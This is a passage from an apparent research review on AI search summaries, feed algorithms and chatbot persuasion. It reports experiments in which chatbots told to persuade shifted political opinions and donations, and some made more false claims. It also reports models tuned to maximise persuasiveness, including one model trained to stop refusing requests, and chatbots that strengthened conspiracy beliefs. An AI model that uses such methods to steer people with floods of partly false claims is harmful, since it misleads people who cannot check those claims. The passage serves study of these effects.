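Next, the system ranks what it has found and writes a summary, which gives some sources more space than others. Huang and colleagues report that the summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and longer sources, and less on social media posts and negatively framed pages, even when they cited them. The citations under an answer are therefore an imperfect guide to where its content came from.

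The summary can also change how certain the material sounds. In the same audit, words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without web search, 1.5% with it, and 1.0% of Google's AI Overviews. The paper's main figure, a 60% reduction in hedging, compares GPT-4o-mini without search to the Overviews. These use different companies' models, so differences in the models' usual writing style may explain part of the gap. The 40% drop within GPT-4o-mini is a better estimate of the effect of search. That drop may be justified, because a model that has just looked something up has less reason to hedge. In the paper's word counts, expressions of certainty also fell, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in the Overviews, although the paper reports that confidence language survived.

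Omission is harder to see. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a news article, describes an experiment in which researchers asked several chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious Danish voters, whom they had constructed from real candidates' answers to an online candidate test. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, while some models never gave the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as their first choice. No single user could have noticed this, because a voter who does not hear of Venstre may simply be a poor match for it. The pattern appears only when someone compares many replies.

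Chatbots may also end an answer by suggesting what to ask next. A user who accepts the suggestion lets the system choose the next topic as well as the answer, so the effect of a small bias could grow over a long conversation. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), asking follow-up questions is the most common way people use chatbots for news, and 42% of these users do it. That figure does not separate questions people thought of themselves from those a chatbot proposed.

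Social media feeds, by contrast, select posts without the user asking for anything. The algorithm adds posts from accounts the user does not follow and decides the order of the whole feed, usually to keep people on the platform. Advertisers can pay for a better position in feeds and search results, though this matters more for shopping than for politics.

### What audits of AI systems find

Even before chatbots, search engines gave some topics a different emphasis than the news did. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting*, a study of Google during the 2020 US election, found that topics ranked in a similar order in search results and in news coverage, but that Google gave some of them noticeably more or less weight. Adding a topic to the query usually changed the results.

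Chatbots seem to follow a similar pattern. Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared the issues, candidates and parties that appeared in chatbot answers, search engines and news sites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When he used ordinary queries, the emphasis on issues and candidates was very similar in all three. The main difference was that chatbots gave the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media concentrated on the larger ones.

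When the queries included personal details, such as an occupation or a political ideology, the chatbots shifted significantly towards a particular set of issues and parties for each kind of user. This may be what the user wanted, since a nurse who mentions her job has some reason to hear about hospitals. But she may not realise how much that one detail has narrowed the answer, and a voter who gives his ideology may hear mostly about the issues his side already talks about. Geiß sees the beginnings of a spiral in which users and chatbots together reinforce partisan selection. His small survey of voters suggests that the effect is currently weak, because few people use chatbots this way and most of those who do ask ordinary questions.

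Audits of the sources that AI systems cite give a more dramatic impression. Huang and colleagues ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and compared the 100 websites that each cited most. GPT-4o-mini's list shared only about 40 websites with the list from Google's ordinary results (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.25). GPT-4o-mini took almost none of its citations from social media and 27.3% from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for Google.

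Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot on 11,500 queries in December 2025. On average, the pages an Overview drew on had a similarity of 0.18 to the first page of ordinary results for the same query, which means fewer than three pages in common when each list has about nine. The similarity between the Overviews and Gemini was even lower, at 0.11, although Google makes both and builds the Overviews on a similar model.

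Huang and colleagues found that 68% of the most-cited websites appeared in both Google's Overviews and its ordinary results. They compared whole websites over thousands of queries, while Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages for each query. Both findings can be true if the Overviews use mostly the same websites but different pages from them. The audits had different results on whether AI search favours authoritative sources. GPT-4o-mini favoured encyclopedias and news agencies, while Google's AI products were less likely than its ordinary search to cite government and educational sites. So there is little basis for general claims about which sources AI search tends to cite, and new versions of each product may behave differently.

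News audits show a similar pattern. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week. GPT-4o-mini returned 1,657 results from 127 websites, while Google News returned 1,677 from 291. Most of GPT-4o-mini's results came from a few of those websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used fewer websites than Google News, but spread its results among them about as evenly as Google News did. GPT-4o-mini favoured somewhat more right-leaning outlets than Google News, and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat more left-leaning ones. *The News with ChatGPT* analysed more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries and found that GPT-4o returned less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News, though slightly less partisan ones.

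None of this shows that AI systems put different issues in front of people. Two newspapers can have no articles in common and still lead with the same strike. Geiß measured issues directly and found little difference on ordinary queries, which suggests that comparing sources exaggerates how far the agendas diverge. Sources still matter for other reasons, including accuracy and who gets paid for the reporting.

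Grossman and colleagues report two findings that are more worrying for agenda-setting. AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of political queries, compared with 51.5% of a representative sample of searches. About a third of them took a stance on sensitive questions, while only 5.6% of Gemini's answers did. Taking a stance is sometimes justified, because some controversial questions have well-supported answers. But a summary that settles a dispute instead of presenting it can leave readers unaware that the dispute exists. The Overviews also varied more than ordinary search results when the researchers repeated a query. This random variation doesn't push the public in any one direction, but two people who ask the same question may start from different material.

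Readers could correct for a narrow summary by opening other pages, but many do not. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI summary appeared. They clicked on a source within the summary in 1% of visits. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because searches that produce one tend to differ from other searches, and some may need no further reading.

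### Do people's priorities follow?

Far fewer researchers have checked whether people adopt the priorities of the systems they use. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands daily for a week in October 2021. Of these, 112 got news mainly from Google's voice assistant, 126 from Facebook and 114 from the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Each day they listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news.

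The researchers expected Google Assistant users to agree with one another on the most important issues less than NOS readers did, but more than Facebook users. Instead, they were the least likely of the three groups to agree. This is consistent with the worry that personalised answers erode a shared agenda, but the evidence is weak. People chose their own channels, so those who get their news from a voice assistant may have had unusual interests to begin with. The survey also predates today's chatbots.

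The best evidence that an algorithm can change priorities comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment, run independently of the company, with 4,965 active US users in summer 2023. At the time, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

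The researchers moved some users of the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed. Those users gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, than users who stayed on the chronological feed. Their average scores on this measure were 42.5% and 37.8% respectively. The difference of 4.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be very small. The score moves in steps of a third, so the effect is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step.

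The algorithm probably did this in part by changing what people saw. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first hundred posts in both feeds from several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from news outlets changed far more, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Someone who switched to the algorithmic feed therefore saw far fewer posts from news outlets and more from activists and entertainers, whatever their politics.

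This may not have been agenda-setting in McCombs and Shaw's sense, because the same people also changed their opinions. Those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. A post about crime can make crime seem more important and argue for a policy at the same time. People who become more conservative may also start to rank conservative issues higher. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary how often a topic appears while keeping the balance of arguments the same.

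### Can a summary change opinions?

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the summaries affect opinions. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on one of four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. The summaries therefore selected which attributes of an issue to emphasise rather than which issues to present, much as newspapers do when they cover a candidate in terms of leadership.

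Summaries that emphasised benefits moved people's attitudes towards the topic by 0.25 standard deviations compared with the control group, and those that emphasised harms moved them by 0.27 in the other direction. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of this size takes someone from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. The control group also saw a search page, so these shifts are the effect of adding a summary to ordinary results.

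The effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were less consistent. Summaries about harms shifted both by just over a fifth of a standard deviation, while summaries about benefits shifted them by less than a tenth, too little to distinguish from chance. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, and both kinds had more effect on some outcomes among people who trusted AI.

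Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a smaller effect, and only on attitudes. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations for harms and 0.10 for benefits, and only the first was statistically significant on its own. Google puts its summaries at the top, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a summary's content matters more than its position. The results don't show how long the effects last or whether people react the same way to a question they chose to search for, and they don't show that anyone came to consider the topic more important.

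*The News with ChatGPT* suggests that getting news through AI can impair people's judgement of what is true. In an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, those who got news through GPT-4o reported learning more than those who used Google News, but were worse at telling true from false claims. They did worst when they used it as a conversational chatbot. Shaw and Nave found similar misplaced confidence when people used ChatGPT on puzzles. The news experiment did not test whether a chatbot that argues for a position can persuade people, because the systems were only supposed to find and summarise news.

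### Why feed experiments disagree

The Republican shift on X surprised many people because an earlier, better-known experiment had found nothing comparable. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election, which moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But the change had no significant effect on their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

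One explanation is that Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off, while the effect on X appeared when researchers switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues tested both directions on X, and people who left the algorithm for the chronological feed did not change their views either. Their Republican-priorities score even rose slightly, by 0.9 points. That group was about three times as large as the group that switched the algorithm on, so the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect equal and opposite to that of switching it on.

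The accounts that people follow may explain the asymmetry. During the experiment, the algorithm showed conservative activists to former chronological users, and some followed them. Followed accounts stay in the chronological feed. When the researchers reconstructed participants' chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not. Long-standing users who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it helped them find, so switching it off may not undo its influence.

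This account is plausible, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it may be incomplete. Only 24% of their participants had been using the chronological feed, which users have to choose deliberately, and people who make that choice may react differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, but reweighting cannot adjust for traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control. They also did not test the mechanism on Facebook, where people mostly follow friends and relatives rather than activists.

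The platforms and periods also differ. X in 2023 was more political than Facebook, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts in the feeds of both Democrats and other users. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed around the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm.

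Swapping one whole feed for another also changes many things at once, and their effects can cancel out. If untrustworthy posts make people angrier and civil ones calm them down, a chronological feed with more of both could leave their feelings unchanged. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* by changing the position of only one kind of post. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants.

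People who saw less of this material felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern University. The researchers removed no posts, and one of them said that users could not notice the reordering. The change was small, but it came from only ten days of reordering, and a platform's operator could do the same to everyone for years. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, a company that did this secretly to change people's politics would be manipulating them, even if every post was genuine.

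Differences in what the researchers measured explain some of the remaining disagreement. Party loyalty develops over many years, and neither the Meta experiment nor the one on X changed how people felt about the parties. The X experiment did change people's opinions on current events and which issues they ranked highest, where views may be less settled. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but they did so by changing how much people saw of the posts most likely to affect those feelings. Together, the experiments suggest that feeds can change what people pay attention to and some of their opinions within weeks, without changing which party they support.

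### How many people get news from chatbots?

The Reuters Institute's international survey found that 10% of people used AI chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% said AI was their main source. Use was 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest, and it was higher among people who already followed the news closely. Most chatbot users therefore have other sources that could supply what a chatbot leaves out.

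These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so they leave out most of the people who see AI summaries while searching. Google shows these summaries by default, so those readers did not choose to get their information from AI. For breaking news, Google often holds back its AI Overviews and shows original reporting instead. Grossman and colleagues found Overviews for only 8.1% of trending queries. AI summaries are therefore likely to have more influence on long-running issues, such as immigration or pensions, than on the day's headlines.

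Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. The survey doesn't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them more or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them.

Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Most of that gap exists because few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents used them for this in the 27 countries where the survey asked about clicking, so roughly four in ten of those users said they clicked through regularly. People tend to overstate such habits, and the Pew figures on actual clicks from Google's summaries are much lower. Chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source.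 Checking a claim against its source can show that the chatbot got it wrong, but is unlikely to reveal an issue the answer left out.

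## How far can a conversation with an AI change people's opinions?

A summary at the top of a search page can slightly shift readers' attitudes by reporting what other pages contain. A chatbot can also argue with its reader. When researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade people on a political issue, one conversation of about ten minutes moves the average answer by about 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions about famous politicians tend to move less, and most of the change fades within months.

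### Contests with skilled people

Whether 13 points is a lot depends on how far a skilled person could shift opinions in the same kind of chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions. Software then paired them at random with an AI or a human who argued for the position. The two exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, and the participant rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue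 from facts and evidence.

The random laypeople came from an online survey panel. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 competitors in a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

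| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Chose the issues; about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

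The AI's smallest lead was over the debaters, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the first two studies, no individual human had a reliably larger effect than the AI's average. Those individual estimates are rough because the human persuaders averaged only 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group. The experiments could therefore have missed one exceptional persuader, but probably not a sizeable group of them.

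The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an answer on a scale without giving anything up. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more. The result was hard to predict, since earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. But giving away part of a pound they have only just received is a low-stakes decision for people, so the result may not tell us much about whether they would agree to a monthly direct debit.

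Some of the conditions favoured the AI. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied, so a campaign volunteer who could paste prepared paragraphs would be faster. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces. Everyone was talking to a stranger, whereas people often change their minds after talking to a friend or a doctor they trust. The findings apply best to text exchanges between strangers, which political campaigns already use heavily.

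### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained the humans and slowed down the AI to test whether this difference explained the AI's lead.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour training sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI's was still 4.1 points larger.

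Slowing the AI down worked much better. When the researchers held some of its replies to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, the AI tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slower conversations had just as many turns as the fast ones, so the AI's usual lead does not come from keeping people talking.

The limit changed the speed and length of messages together, and so changed how much information the AI gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants who met the restricted version rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in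 persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

Those percentages describe 13 averages, and groups of persuaders differ in many ways besides how many claims they make. The coached debaters' results also fit the explanation poorly. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12, so they seem to have got more out of each claim. Claim volume probably explains much of the AI's advantage over people, but not everything that makes someone persuasive.

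Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that their data do not show why more claims persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little more. Hearing more claims might also make people more likely to encounter the one argument that matters to them. Or they might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong without evaluating the claims, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts for people who lack the time or motivation to think.

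### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The instruction to argue from facts came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a dialogue than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more.

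Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. This pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, but not among commercial models, whose makers tune them in different and undisclosed ways. That tuning, called post-training, can matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. By the study's estimate, a company would need about a hundred times the computing power to gain as much from size alone. An update that users barely notice can therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive, whether or not its maker intended that.

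The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. In the method that worked, a second model learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need a big company's resources. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

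Training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference. But in an experiment with 835 people, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that imitating persuasive arguments made the model more persuasive, by 0.3 standard deviations. A further stage that taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added nothing. However, they started with a small model they had already trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, so some of the improvement may just have come from repairing its writing.

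The choice of persuasive strategy mattered as much as training. In the 2025 study, researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while telling it to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences, both did worse than the simple instruction. Random assignment makes these results stronger evidence that information persuades people than the correlation across groups in the 2026 experiments.

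The extra facts were less reliable. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author on the study, suggested that a model required to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

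On this explanation, the errors are a by-product of persuasion and do not cause it. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2025 when they told one model to make up facts. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company might therefore be able to remove a chatbot's false claims without making it much less persuasive, if it could find enough true claims to replace them.

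### Voters and candidates

People usually know less about a policy than about the politicians they see every day, so their opinions of candidates should be harder to change. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues tested this before elections in three countries by randomly assigning voters to chat with an AI that supported one of the two main candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers instructed the AI to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

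The American experiment, with 2,306 people, took place about two months before the 2024 election between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Voters moved between 1.5 and 4 points out of 100 towards the candidate they opposed, though Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, and Science News disagree on which side moved further. Even the smaller shift is large for a campaign, and Waldron estimates that the larger one was roughly four times the effect of traditional political advertisements. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. Voters there may have had less settled views of the candidates, but the experiments were not designed to explain the difference. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report similarly large effects from a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which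 few people probably had firm opinions.

People who warm to a candidate seldom change how they intend to vote. Rand said that about one in 25 American respondents reported a change in how they intended to vote, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain noted that the researchers did not measure actual votes and that the participants were volunteers.

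The reasons for the AI's success match the British findings. Conversations about policy worked better than conversations about personality, and the AI became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Its claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false ones. An AI model checked the claims, and its own political bias could have produced this difference. The researchers compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people, which makes bias a less likely explanation. If the difference is real, supporters of different parties who rely on the same chatbot would get material of different quality.

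### Does it help to know the listener?

A common fear is that an AI system with information about each voter could work out how to persuade them individually. Studies disagree on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive, partly because the studies tailor messages to different things about a person.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) personalised messages by matching them to psychological profiles. They had a language model write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", then asked 120 people which was more effective. Extraverts tended to choose the one written for extraverts. The researchers found a similar pattern for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. The pattern held in a second sample of 471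 people, even among those who knew that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used GPT-4 to tailor political messages to demographic facts such as age, gender, race and party. GPT-4's messages changed people's attitudes, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the generic ones.

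Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that simple facts such as demographic traits were the wrong thing to tailor to, and that GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages anyway. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that there had been little tailoring but defended the use of demographic traits. These traits strongly shape political attitudes, they argued, and campaigns have this information about voters, whereas they rarely have personality scores. But software can estimate personality from Facebook likes, spending and other digital traces, as Matz and colleagues note. Neither side claims that personalisation never works.

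The studies also differ in what they compared and measured. In their first experiments, Matz and colleagues asked people to compare an advertisement matched to their personality with one written for the opposite personality. An extravert can prefer the matched advertisement without finding it better than a good generic one. People can also rate an advertisement as effective without changing their minds. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with generic ones and measured opinions, which is closer to what a campaign would want to know.

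Other studies disagree on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that advertisements matched to personality had a small but consistent advantage, worth about 2.5 extra people in every hundred. The measure was again how persuasive people found the message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one.

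Dalmiere and colleagues report that in Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. The comparison changes both the persuader and what the persuader knows, so the difference can't be attributed to personalisation alone. In Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment, texts that GPT-4 wrote to fit each reader's profile were no more persuasive than neutral text.

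The best estimate of the effect of personal information comes from the 76,977-person study, because it is by far the largest and measured changes in opinion. Some of its models were given the participant's starting view and their reasons for holding it. Others were also trained on, or given, details such as age, ideology and party. Across all the methods, personal information added 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6), about a fifth of what the instruction to use facts added.

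The study did not use personality data, so it does not settle the argument about personality. It also measured only the added effect of giving the chatbot a file of personal data at the start of a conversation. A chatbot can learn about people from their replies and adapt to them, so both groups probably received some tailoring. Still, on present evidence, a persuader would be only slightly less effective without any personal data.

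### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained a month after the conversations. In the American election experiment, about a third remained.

The contests with expert persuaders had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered the same questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

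The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who return to a survey may differ from those who don't. But the AI's lead remained when the researchers checked for uneven dropout. Some effect was still present at the follow-up, which also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

The AI retained 14% of its effect, while the slower human persuaders retained 5%. If the AI had worked by producing so much text that people had no time to think, its effect should have faded faster than theirs, because opinions formed without much thought tend to be less stable. Both remainders are too small and uncertain to support a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that the AI's persuasion was shallower.

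For most purposes, a remaining effect of 1.9 points from one conversation is small. Many people now talk to a chatbot every day, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or add to it.

### Persuasion towards truth and away from it

Most policy questions have no agreed answer, so it is hard to judge whether people moved in the right direction. Conspiracy theories offer a clearer test. In *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction persisted at a two-month follow-up. A later experiment, which Waldron describes, found that the AI's arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the content of the arguments persuaded them, and that they were not simply deferring to a machine.

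Those results were among the most hopeful in the field, because people who believe in conspiracies are often thought to be unmoved by evidence. In 2026, however, Costello and colleagues published *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Chatbots can therefore weaken or strengthen these beliefs, depending on their instructions. Similarly, in the election experiments, one chatbot moved people towards Harris and another moved similar people towards Trump.

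This symmetry makes the role of facts less reassuring. People respond to the evidence they are shown, and the person who writes the chatbot's instructions decides which side that evidence supports. If people responded only to the overall balance of evidence, an AI with a bad case would persuade far fewer of them than an AI with a good one.

### Is being moved by many facts a loss of agency?

These chatbots appear to persuade people rationally. They were most persuasive when they supplied evidence and less persuasive when they used more psychological techniques. Vargiu and Nai take this as a hopeful sign that civility and facts still matter in politics. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. Someone who knew little about a housing policy and has just heard a dozen true and relevant facts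 about it has good reason to revise her opinion, and it would be odd to say she had lost control of her beliefs.

The main objection is that listeners could hardly tell which facts were true. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion.

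In the 2025 study, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or roughly five true claims and one false one. In the most persuasive configurations, it contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about sixteen true and seven false. A listener in the second conversation hears about three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones. She knows more afterward, but she also has more false beliefs to reason from and no good way to tell which ones are false.

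Part of the problem is that the reader has time to follow the AI's argument but not to check it. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary pace of 250 words a minute. In a 14-minute conversation, that leaves about eleven seconds to check each of the 37 claims, even if the reader writes nothing herself.

False claims and excessive volume threaten agency in different ways, though. If a listener believes an invented statistic and reasons sensibly from it, she is using her judgement on bad material, and more accurate models would solve that. But if she agrees because there seemed to be so many points, she has hardly used her judgement, even if every point is true. So it matters which of the three explanations for claim volume is correct. If people weigh each claim, or find the one argument that bears on their own concerns, the process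 is close to rational persuasion. If they treat the length of the list as proof, it is closer to Anna's experience with the forty pages. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by adding weak or irrelevant claims to a strong case and testing whether they make it more persuasive.

The evidence on the quality of AI arguments is suggestive at best. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates among 13 students and nine versions of three language models. When thousands of readers compared excerpts, all nine AI versions ranked above every student for persuasiveness. Under a formal system that tracks what each side has claimed and conceded, the AI versions did substantially worse and the students were competitive. This might mean that readers reward fluency over logic. It might also reflect the system's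 rules. A debater loses by conceding or withdrawing the opening claim, so a model that habitually gives ground to be polite would score badly even if its arguments were good.

Lawyers, campaigners and charities also choose facts to suit their side, and we don't usually say that they rob their listeners of agency. A defender of AI persuasion can fairly make this comparison, but audiences at a trial or an election normally hear from the other side too, and human advocates speak slowly enough for people to object. People who know they are listening to an advocate can allow for what the advocate leaves out. The voters in the election experiments could have done this, but many of them still shifted their views.

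Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect of AI persuasion on citizens depends on what it replaces. People could end up better informed if it replaces misleading leaflets, but worse informed if it replaces a careful newspaper. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, and participants had little chance of knowing which kind they were talking to.

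## Can AI systems steer what people buy, choose and do?

In experiments, AI systems have changed what people do as well as what they think. When researchers told a chatbot to promote certain books, 61% of shoppers chose one of them, compared with 22% when a search engine listed such books first. Other chatbots have steered people towards bad purchases in imaginary situations and persuaded people to sign real petitions. The effects vary widely between tasks, and the methods that best change opinions are not always the best at getting people to act.

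### Books with secret sponsors

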